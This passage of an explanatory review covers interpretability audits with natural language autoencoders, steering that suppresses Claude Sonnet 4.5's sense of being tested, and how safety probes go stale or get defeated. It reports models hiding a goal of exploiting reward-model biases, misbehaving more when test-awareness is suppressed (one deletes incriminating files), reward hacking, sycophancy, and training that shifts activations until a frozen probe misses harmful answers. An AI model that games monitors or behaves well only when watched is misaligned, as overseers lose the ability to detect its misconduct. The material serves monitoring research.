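The researchers could check other findings in the audit with methods that did not depend on the NLA. In one test, they rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question and that they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The descriptions also referred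 to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

Anthropic has continued to use NLAs in audits. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs revealed cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned.

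### Results on an auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting supposed biases in reward models. An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover why the model behaved oddly. Listing the model's habits was not enough to succeed, because the agent also had to show the model had learned that these habits exploited documented biases.

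Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In earlier versions of this game, successful auditors had relied on the documents describing the biases, either by searching them or by using a sparse autoencoder trained on them. The NLA was trained only on generic text.

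The NLA did have two advantages. It began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights had already been trained on the documents, although this would also be true in a real audit. The researchers also read a layer near the middle of the network, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for the biases. NLAs trained on a later layer described individual biases but never their connection with reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

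The NLA mainly helped agents connect habits they had already noticed to a common cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. When agents could search only the model's pretraining documents, the NLA gave no benefit, because a search for "reward model" found the answer almost immediately. It did help when agents could search all the training data, where they mostly looked at data from later stages of training instead. Without the training data, even agents with an NLA failed at least 85% of the time, so failing to find a hidden goal this way is weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

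### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers who find a representation of being tested can also suppress it and see whether the model behaves differently. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before it published NLAs, in the work that influenced Nanda. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 14 directions in the activations that might represent suspicion. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the activations for paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

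The main test used 100 scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence. Normally, in over 80% of them, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it was being tested, and it misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common. Misbehaviour rose to 8–9% when the most effective directions were suppressed, but for most directions it was between 1% and 5% or stayed at zero. Suppressing ten random features with the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so the increase was not just caused by disturbing the model.

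In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete incriminating files, without mentioning a test. With one of the directions suppressed, it deleted them. This suggests that an unspoken suspicion of being tested contributed to the refusal. Anthropic also considers other explanations, such as that the steering impaired the model's reasoning or that the directions partly represented ethical behaviour.

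Steering raised misbehaviour to only a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research and left it at zero in those about financial crime. Even with the most effective steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often on the main test than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, which did so about 11% of the time. Recognising tests therefore accounts for some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, but probably not most of it.

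Similar steering of Opus 4.6 modestly increased its cooperation with harmful instructions, according to the system card that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offers two possible explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or it may recognise misuse partly by asking itself whether a request is a test, which it would also do in real use.

A model might also detect the steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to detect steering identified up to 95.5% of steering directions for concepts absent from their training, with no false alarms, though this did not help them resist the steering. Even though these models were specially trained, auditors can't assume that a model will never detect steering.

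Editing an NLA's text descriptions can steer a model. In a toy experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while adding a random vector had less effect. The description had therefore captured something that influenced the answer. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model.

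### When a fluent description is wrong

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. One description of a prompt about a poem included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. A false statement can even improve the reconstruction. If a text is about Korean history, naming a Korean chronicle that the text never mentions may move the rebuilt vector closer to the original.

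Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the claims in the Opus 4.6 descriptions against the text the model had read. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. The overall rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

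These tests cover only claims about the text. When an NLA describes a model as suspecting a trick, researchers have nothing similar to check the description against. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it might infer something from an activation that the original model had not. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for repeated themes and try to confirm them with other methods.

Bazzani and Mossing devised tests with known answers for NLAs trained on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. In one, the model had to identify a writer's native language, a writer's age group or the period of a book. It usually did better from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than from the text itself, so the NLA was extracting information that the model had but could not report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an NLA would have less to add on such questions.

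Longer training did not always help. Scores for identifying a book's period and for naming a plausible method behind a maths answer rose and then fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. Scores for judging whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer did not improve after the first 100 of 500 training steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a study in which NLAs and several other activation-based methods were no better than using the transcript alone at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour.

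The descriptions became substantially more accurate after 50 extra training steps in which a language model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. This did little harm to most other scores, whereas doing it throughout training had made the descriptions vague. But the language model could only judge claims it could verify from the text, so the descriptions might become more convincing without becoming any more accurate about what the activations represented.

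For now, NLAs require too much computation to use beyond audits and investigations. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so covering every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a passage and described the average. This helped reveal that a model internally represented a record as invented while writing it, because the signal was present throughout the invented passage. Averaging made a secret word harder to recover because its signal was concentrated in one place.

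### Training the model to be easier to read

All of these methods try to read a model as it is. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) instead changes the model, giving Qwen3.6-27B an additional role, the observer, which answers questions about what the assistant has done or will do. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant but has its own place in the conversation.

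Some training questions asked what the assistant would do next, and the researchers could check the answers by running it. Others gave the observer only a response that the assistant had produced under a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and asked it to explain the response. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the observer to reason about harder questions, including how the assistant would respond to an edited prompt. For most of training, they also trained the assistant to keep behaving as it had before.

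On five tests of dishonesty and other misconduct, the observer had an average AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for GLM-5.3, a larger model that read the transcripts, and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two larger models trained on the same data as the observer reached 0.684 and 0.647, so the observer probably benefited from sharing the assistant's weights. When the observer and GLM-5.3 both reasoned before answering, they scored about the same (0.823 and 0.822).

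The training also made the assistant easier for other methods to read. The clearest example is a test of sycophancy, in which the monitor must detect whether the assistant changed its verdict on a moral dilemma to agree with the user. The table gives AUROCs for the original assistant, one trained on general examples of honest answers, and the one with the observer.

| Method | Original | Honesty training | Observer training |
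|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.829 |
| GLM-5.3 reading the transcript | 0.697 | 0.785 | 0.799 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.754 | 0.849 | 0.902 |

Each assistant produced its own transcripts, so some of the improvement could come from easier cases. Easier cases probably don't explain the oracle's gain, because honesty training helped GLM-5.3 almost as much but didn't help the oracle. Observer training seems to have made the assistant's activations easier to interpret.

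Sycophancy was a favourable case. Averaged over all five tests, the oracle's AUROC rose from 0.796 to 0.849. Most methods did slightly worse at detecting reward hacking, meaning attempts to cheat on a coding task, though that test had only 40 examples. The whole study used one model. Keeping the oracle's role separate from the assistant's also seems to matter. When the researchers gave similar training directly to the assistant, the oracle's AUROC for detecting false claims to have run code fell from 0.858 to 0.684, and they do not know why.

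## What happens to a readout when the model is updated

Developers often leave a readout unchanged after they compress or fine-tune the model it was built on, or replace that model with a newer release. Staleness is the accuracy the readout loses as a result. Most of the evidence concerns linear probes, which are simple enough that basic geometry shows which changes to the model matter.

### How an update can change a probe's score

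If an update moves an activation vector *x* by *d*, a linear probe's score, *w · x + b*, changes by *w · d*, so only movement along *w* affects the score. With *w* = (1, 0), for example, moving a prompt's activations from (2, 1) to (2, 5) leaves the score unchanged, while moving them to (3, 1) raises it by 1. When the vector has 4,096 numbers, 4,095 independent directions are perpendicular to *w*, so an update can change the activations a lot with little effect on the score.

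A probe's AUROC depends on how far apart harmful and benign prompts score. Let *s* be the distance between the two average scores, measured in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A separation of 2 gives an AUROC of 0.92.

An update may rotate the direction from the average activation on benign prompts to the average activation on harmful ones. Tsatsos shows that if the two groups of activations form round clouds of equal size, and the update only turns this direction by an angle θ away from the probe's, the probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. A 30° rotation leaves 87% of the separation and an AUROC of 0.89, while a 60° rotation leaves half of it and an AUROC of 0.76.

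An update can also shift every prompt's activations along *w* by the same amount. The scores keep their ranking, but the old threshold is now in the wrong place. Suppose benign scores have a mean of 0, harmful scores have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign prompts. The table shows what happens if the developer keeps that threshold after different updates.

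| Effect of the update | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or movement perpendicular to *w* | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Rotation by 30° around the average benign prompt | 1% | 27% | 0.89 |
| All scores rise by 1 | 9% | 75% | 0.92 |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.04% | 9% | 0.92 |

A developer who checked only AUROC would notice the rotation but miss both shifts, which do more damage. A wider spread of benign scores would also increase false positives. If their standard deviation rose from 1 to 1.5, about 6% of benign prompts would cross the threshold.

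### Compression and fine-tuning

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the broadest test of staleness so far. Duan trained probes on the instruction-tuned versions of two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and distinguished XSTest's unsafe prompts from their safe lookalikes. Duan then froze the probes and applied them to updated versions of the same models.

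Some of the updates quantised the model, storing its numbers in fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. A developer can keep these matrices separate or merge them into the model. QLoRA trains them on a model already quantised to 4 bits. The fine-tuning data covered general instructions, refusals and the removal of personal information.

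With six layers and five training samples for each probe, this gave 2,520 comparisons. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop and a final AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three families of methods) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
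| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation is designed to preserve the model's outputs, and it apparently preserves most of what the probes read as well. Fine-tuning has no such constraint. Separate and merged LoRA gave near-identical results, so the losses came from the change to the weights rather than the way the model was run.

Results varied even more between probes than between updates. Across all updates, the personal-information probes had a big drop in 57% of comparisons, the harmfulness probes in 36%, the high-stakes probes in 21% and the XSTest probes in 8%. Personal information is a narrow, detailed property, and some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the models handled it. These probes also started with the lowest AUROC, a median of 0.85, so they had the least room to drop before they failed. However, fine-tuning a behaviour doesn't always harm the probe for it, as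 the XSTest probes stayed comparatively stable when the models were trained to refuse.

Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The updates had therefore mostly moved the information to where the old probes couldn't read it.

Duan also tried to predict which probes an update would degrade, using facts known beforehand such as the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the kind of update planned. For kinds of update absent from the predictor's training data, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. The predictions are good enough to decide which probes to retest first, but not to replace retesting.

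### When the threshold no longer fits

Duan did not report how many false alarms each probe would raise if its threshold stayed the same. Shire and Kim measured this in November in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026). They trained probes on publicly released models to detect harmful prompts, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to a later release or training stage of the same model.

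The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, between the base version of Mistral-7B and the instruction-tuned one. On a service with a million harmless prompts a day, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The probe also detected more harmful prompts, 79% instead of 40%, because their scores had risen as well. AUROC hardly changed, falling from 0.917 to 0.911.

Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the scores moved the other way. The probe's detection rate fell from 74% to 37%, while its AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973. A developer would probably notice a flood of false alarms within hours, but could easily mistake a drop in detections for a drop in misuse.

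Shire and Kim ran 18 such tests in two groups of nine. In the first group, which consisted mostly of base models and their instruction-tuned successors, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight tests. In the second group, where most of the models were already assistants before the update, the rate at least doubled in two tests and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes had gone stale.

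A shift in the mean score alone doesn't fully account for these changes. In the second group, adjusting the mean of the old scores reproduced the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 73% of 63 comparisons. Adjusting the standard deviation as well raised this to 90%.

Safety training seems especially likely to move the threshold. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base Mistral model on either general instructions or PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After only 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times with the safety data. Further training did not make the problem worse. The researchers suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful. Each result comes from a single training run.

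In this experiment, after 25 steps of safety training, the average shift in activations on benign prompts was almost perpendicular to *w* at the layer the probe normally read, with only about 4% of its length along *w*. But the shift was so long that this small component still had a large effect, and the share of harmful prompts flagged rose by 27 percentage points.

Measures of overall similarity between two models can therefore be misleading. On a standard similarity index, where 1 means that two models arrange the prompts identically, the base versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 scored at least 0.99 at every layer tested, yet the probe's false-positive rate roughly tripled.

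The most direct check is to run stored benign prompts through the updated model and count the alarms. Across 156 combinations of model, dataset and layer in the first group, this check identified 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly found no such change in 89% of the others. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria identified only 2% of the cases with such a change.

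### Large rotations with little loss

Tsatsos reached a more reassuring conclusion in October after applying four base-model probes, unchanged, to two successors of each model. These were the developer's own chat model and a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on reasoning written by its larger R1 model.

The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. For the distilled models, rotation alone should have left the old probes with 82% to 86% of the separation that a newly trained probe could achieve. They kept 88% to 98%, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect their output. Prompts were also slightly easier to classify in the successors than in the base models, which offset some of the loss.

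Tsatsos also measured the rotation of 38 unrelated directions, such as the one separating prompts that begin with "How" from other prompts. Most had rotated by similar amounts during distillation, so a 30° rotation is an ordinary result of distillation and a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

A much smaller angle can badly damage a classifier if it measures how far each text's whole vector moves rather than how far the direction between the classes rotates. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* reports that artificial noise equivalent to moving each vector by about 1° cut the AUROC of safety classifiers from 0.85 to 0.50, while their average confidence fell by only 14%. Rotating the direction between two classes by 1° would preserve 99.98% of their separation. But if all the vectors point in nearly the same direction, moving each one by 1° may be a large change compared with the gap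 between the classes. Real updates may also change the vectors in a more orderly way than artificial noise does.

Like Shire and Kim, Tsatsos found that the ranking survived. Tsatsos used the probes' default threshold rather than setting one for a particular false-positive rate. At that threshold, the false-alarm rate on benign OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful rose from 29–42% on the base models to 38–68% on the distilled ones.

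Tsatsos and Duan disagree about the ranking itself, partly because they tested different sets of tasks. Tsatsos trained probes only on XSTest, the task on which Duan's probes were most stable. Duan's worst results came from personal-information probes, which Tsatsos did not test.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained ordinary linear probes on XSTest for two Qwen2.5 models. Fine-tuning the models with LoRA or QLoRA on just 256 or 512 examples about refusals lowered the probes' AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.10.

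The choice of layer may matter. Duan tested six fixed layers, and Bakker and Louizos averaged their results over the same six. Tsatsos chose layers that worked well on held-out data, as did Shire and Kim. Shire and Kim's AUROC changed by at most 0.006 at the chosen layers but fell by up to 0.106 at others. But layer choice probably doesn't explain everything, because a simpler classifier that Tsatsos tried at every layer lost at most 0.03.

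Duan also read only the last token of each prompt in its chat format, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the raw text. The last token of a chat prompt is where the model prepares its reply, so training it to reply differently may change the activations there more than elsewhere. Finally, Duan counted individual failures, which averages can hide. In one of Tsatsos's analyses, a probe lost 0.125 on prompts about historical events but only 0.019 on average. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

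### Probes on a model that is still training

Probes can fail much faster when the model is still in training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, July 2026) reported that probes fitted to small models fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still in the activations, since fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, without any labels, restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases. Undoing a rotation restored only about half of the lost performance, so training had also stretched or skewed the activations.

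These models were far smaller than any a company would deploy, so the number of steps does not show how often a developer should update a probe. The result matters mainly for developers who want to monitor a model during training, because a probe fitted at the start may be useless long before training ends.

Dingeto contrasts this drift with a case in which the information disappeared. To make natural language autoencoders more accurate, the model itself was trained to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions. This training removed details that the reconstructions had left out, and even newly trained probes could not find them. The model predicted text as well as before, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the loss.

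Dingeto proposes training the model to keep chosen information readable. The method, RECAP, attaches small linear predictors to the model during training and adds their errors to the training loss. The predictors might be trained to detect, for example, whether certain words appeared in the text. Because they learn alongside the model, they don't become outdated as it changes. On Pythia-160M, newly trained probes for 64 chosen words reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. Any harm to the model's text predictions was too small to distinguish from zero.

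The predictors can be misleading if nobody checks them. When Dingeto used 512 words, most of them rare, the simplest version got a low error by always predicting "absent". An independently trained probe showed that the information had not become readable at all. Giving more weight to the rare positive cases fixed the problem. A developer would also have to choose in advance which information to make readable, and the presence of a word is far easier to label than an intention to deceive.

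### Repairing a stale probe

Retraining the probe is the most reliable repair, but it requires labelled examples of both classes. If an update lowered a probe's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.85, recovering 98% of the loss would bring it back to 0.948. A developer can reuse the labels on stored prompts if those labels describe the prompts themselves. If the labels describe what the model did, such as whether it lied, someone has to collect and label new responses from the updated model.

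A probe doesn't need retraining when only its threshold is wrong. In most of Shire and Kim's comparisons, a new probe had almost the same AUROC as the old one. To correct the old probe's threshold, they ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and set the threshold near the tenth-highest score. This brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests of the first group. The method needs no new labels because the developer already knows the prompts are benign.

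Resetting the threshold cannot restore lost separation between harmful and benign prompts. In the Mistral example, the reset probe detected 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update. The benign prompts used to reset the threshold must also resemble those the monitor will process. Live traffic is a risky substitute because the share of harmful prompts in it can change. When that share rose from 1% to 5% around the time of the update, a method that used traffic to match the new threshold to the old one reduced detection to between 20% and 32%.

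Aligning the activations is the method that worked for Dingeto. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions and fits a matrix *M* and a vector *c* that convert new activations into approximations of the old ones:

$$x_{\text{old}}\approx Mx_{\text{new}}+c,\qquad \text{score}=w\cdot(Mx_{\text{new}}+c)+b$$

The old probe then reads the converted activations. The conversion requires either the old model or its stored activations for those prompts. In a targeted test, Duan used alignment to repair all 111 stale probes. The test used a lenient standard, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70, but the actual recovery was nearly complete. For instance, the personal-information probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally.

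Aligning the activations doesn't reliably repair the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on 27 updates. With the more flexible map, the false-positive rate was too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. With the other, which allowed only rotations and reflections, it was off by that much in 13. A developer who aligns the activations should still count alarms on benign prompts and reset the threshold if necessary.

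Relative representations take more preparation but can make a probe portable. Bakker and Louizos describe each input by its angles to a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors:

$$r_i(x)=\arccos\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}\right)$$

Here *g(x)* joins the activations from all layers into one long vector, and *a_i* is the *i*-th anchor. With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. A prompt might be at 40° to the first anchor and 75° to the second. If two models arrange prompts in similar ways, their lists will be similar too, and a probe trained on one model's lists can be used on the other's. The developer only has to run the anchors through the new model and doesn't need labels.

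On average, the transferred probes kept 85% to 99% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the new model, depending on the task. An ordinary probe performed no better than chance on trivia questions when transferred between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose vectors have the same length. A relative probe from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.948 on multiple-choice questions when applied to one with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model.

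The failures are hard to anticipate. Transferred probes that predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem had an AUROC of only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. Probes for unsafe replies also transferred poorly to some newer models. Developers need labelled examples from the new model to detect these failures, which reduces the advantage of a transfer method that otherwise requires none.

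After the refusal fine-tuning described above, AUROC fell by 0.001 to 0.042 for relative probes, compared with 0.05 to 0.10 for ordinary probes. The researchers combined six layers and kept the anchors' activations from before the update. Recomputing these activations with the updated model did not reliably improve the results. Relative probes that read one layer at a time did worse than ordinary probes in most tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, so much of the improvement may come from combining layers.

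| Repair | Data needed after the update | Effect on AUROC | Effect on false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the probe | Labelled harmful and benign examples | Recovers a median of 98% of the loss (Duan) | Needs a new threshold |
| Reset the threshold | Known benign prompts | None | Returns to within about 2% of target (Shire and Kim) |
| Align old and new activations | Unlabelled prompts run through both versions | Repaired all 111 stale probes (Duan) and all nine (Dingeto) | Often still wrong (Shire and Kim) |
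| Relative representations | None for a fine-tuned model; unlabelled anchors for a different one | Loses 0.001 to 0.042 after fine-tuning; keeps 85% to 99% of above-chance AUROC across models (Bakker and Louizos) | Threshold still needs checking |

After every update, a developer can start with the simplest check, which is to run stored benign and harmful prompts through the new model. If only the alarm rate has changed, the developer can reset the threshold. If the probe has become worse at ranking harmful prompts above benign ones, the developer can align or retrain it.

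### Reinforcement learning

Most of these updates taught the model to imitate examples. Reinforcement learning often changes a model less. Tsatsos briefly examined base models that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning alone. The trained models' activations were almost identical to those of the original models, and the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

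Other evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning does less damage than supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, two openly documented model families, both end post-training with reinforcement learning. In Shire and Kim's tests, this stage changed the false-positive rate by only 6% and 10% of its previous value. They also describe a study, still under review, that followed probes through every post-training stage of two models and found that most of the damage came from the supervised stage. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured behaviour instead of probes and found that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards moved alignment test scores by an average of 1.5 percentage points, substantially less than supervised fine-tuning did.

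There is at least one exception. *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026), a blog post about FAR.AI's *Obfuscation Atlas*, reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on a coding task cut a deception probe's AUROC from 0.991 to 0.376 on material unrelated to that task. The reward included no penalty from the probe. Resetting the threshold would not have helped, because the probe now scored honest examples above deceptive ones more often than not.

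The name of a training method is probably a poor guide to how stale a probe will become. A short reinforcement learning run that rewards correct maths answers may barely change the activations. Developers now use reinforcement learning on a much larger scale to produce agents, and we can't tell from these small studies how well a probe would work after such training.

### Circuits and features after an update

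Researchers have studied circuits across updates much less systematically. Tsatsos's review includes a 2024 study by Prakash and colleagues, who worked out how a model tracks which entity has which attribute. After fine-tuning, the same components did the same job, but more strongly.

Refusal is less consistent. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post, found that chat training strengthened a mechanism already present in the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, but added different mechanisms to LLaMA 1 7B. Tsatsos also cites a 2026 study by Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, who found that the way a model computes refusals depends on the post-training method. A circuit for an ability the base model already has may therefore last longer than one for behaviour that post-training is meant to change, which is often what overseers care about.

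When a model is updated, its features seem to survive better than their meanings do. Tsatsos describes an experiment in which a sparse autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.9% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.0% for one trained on the chat model itself. The same approach worked poorly for an early Gemma model. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue in *Feature Drift* that the base model's features remain relevant after chat training but become active in different contexts. If so, a feature's old label or alarm threshold could be wrong even if the autoencoder still reconstructs the activations well.

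Duan measured a failure rate for probes, but none of these studies provides one for circuits. An auditor who relies on a circuit can repeat the original interventions and faithfulness tests on the updated model, which takes much less work than finding a new circuit. Checking only that most of the same connections still look important would not be enough, because Rai and colleagues found that this overlap barely distinguished circuits that transferred from those that did not.

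## What happens when a readout is used in training

Once a probe can detect bad behaviour, a developer may want to train the model until the probe stops detecting it. Deception is the obvious case, because people who grade replies by reading them may reward a convincing lie. But this training rewards a low score, not good behaviour itself, so it can end in any of four ways:

| | Score stays high | Score falls |
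|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour stops | The probe raises false alarms, and the developer keeps training for no reason | Training has worked |
| Bad behaviour continues | The probe still works, and the developer can see that training has failed | The probe misses the behaviour, and the developer may think training has worked |

A developer cannot tell from a falling score alone which of the two outcomes in the last column has occurred. Ordinary updates can also make a probe out of date, but they may raise or lower its scores, whereas training on the score pushes it down.

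### Frozen, updated and retrained probes

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, tested this on two small models that readily answered harmful requests. One was a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, and the other was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which had never learned to refuse. At each training step, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and a probe scored every token of its answers. For one token and one probe, the loss was

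$$\text{loss}=\max(0,\;1+z)+\beta\cdot\text{KL}$$

where *z* is the probe's score, with positive values meaning "harmful". The KL term measures how far the model's answers to ordinary prompts have drifted from the original model's, and *β* sets how heavily that drift counts. A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the loss, while a token at −1 or below adds only the KL term.

The researchers compared three training regimes. In the frozen regime, they left the probe unchanged throughout. In the continuously updated regime, they trained the probe some more after every step, using the same labelled examples but the model's new activations. In the retrained regime, they discarded the probe after every step and fitted a new one from scratch.

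The table gives results for a single linear probe. Harmfulness is an automated grader's average score, from 0 to 1, on 40 harmful requests. The AUROC is for a new probe fitted after training.

| Regime | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | Fresh probe's AUROC, Mistral | Fresh probe's AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
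| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Retrained | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

When the probe was frozen during training, its term in the loss fell to zero, but the models remained harmful. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted together until the probe classified both as harmless. The two classes remained separate, as they do when an ordinary update shifts all activations uniformly, so a newly trained probe could still distinguish them. More generally, people can train a model to defeat a fixed monitor.

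The updated probes rotated by up to about 90° as they followed the moving activations, so a uniform shift lowered the loss only briefly and the models' behaviour changed. In this study, repeatedly refitting the probe mostly didn't damage later oversight more than using a fixed probe, although it did make some later layers harder to read. Greater damage might have been expected because refitting penalises the model for being readable by any linear probe, not just one. Training lasted at most 50 steps, which may be too short for such damage to appear.

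The continuously updated models did not learn to refuse, explicitly refusing in at most 1% of their answers. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially Mistral's, broke down into repetitive or empty text. A probe's score penalises bad answers without specifying a good one. The improvement was also fragile. Further training on 400 harmless conversations raised one updated Llama model's harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, which does refuse, stayed at about 0.12 after the same training.

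The AUROCs come from labelled answers in an existing dataset, not from the trained models' own answers. They therefore show that the models still represent harm in text they read, but not that a probe would catch harm that a model had learned to disguise in its own writing. When the researchers ran a fresh probe on a harmless recipe written by a trained model, the highest scores fell on the word "bomb", so the probe was at least partly responding to vocabulary.

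Libon and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B with continuously updated probes for dishonesty. Its honesty on MASK rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the kind of probe, and its answers stayed coherent. Fresh probes still detected instructed lies almost perfectly. They reached only 0.69 to 0.72 on MASK, but probes were already weak there before training, at 0.73.

### Using the score as a reward

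Libon and colleagues let the training signal pass through the probe, so training could lower an answer's score by changing the underlying activations. Alternatively, a developer can calculate the score separately and use it only as a reward, which makes low-scoring answers more likely. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) compared the two approaches in training meant to stop a model from cheating on tasks. Passing the signal through the probe badly degraded the original probe even when the cheating stopped, though a new linear probe worked. When the score served only as a reward, the original probe remained largely reliable.

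Fel and colleagues then returned to Libon and colleagues' harmlessness task. They ran the trained model's answers through a frozen copy of the original model and calculated the reward from a fixed direction in the copy's activations. At the same level of general ability, this produced less harmful models than continuously updated probes and preserved detection better. A fixed readout can therefore work if the model producing the activations is also fixed. The copy always processes a given answer in the same way, so the trained model can improve its score only by changing its answer.

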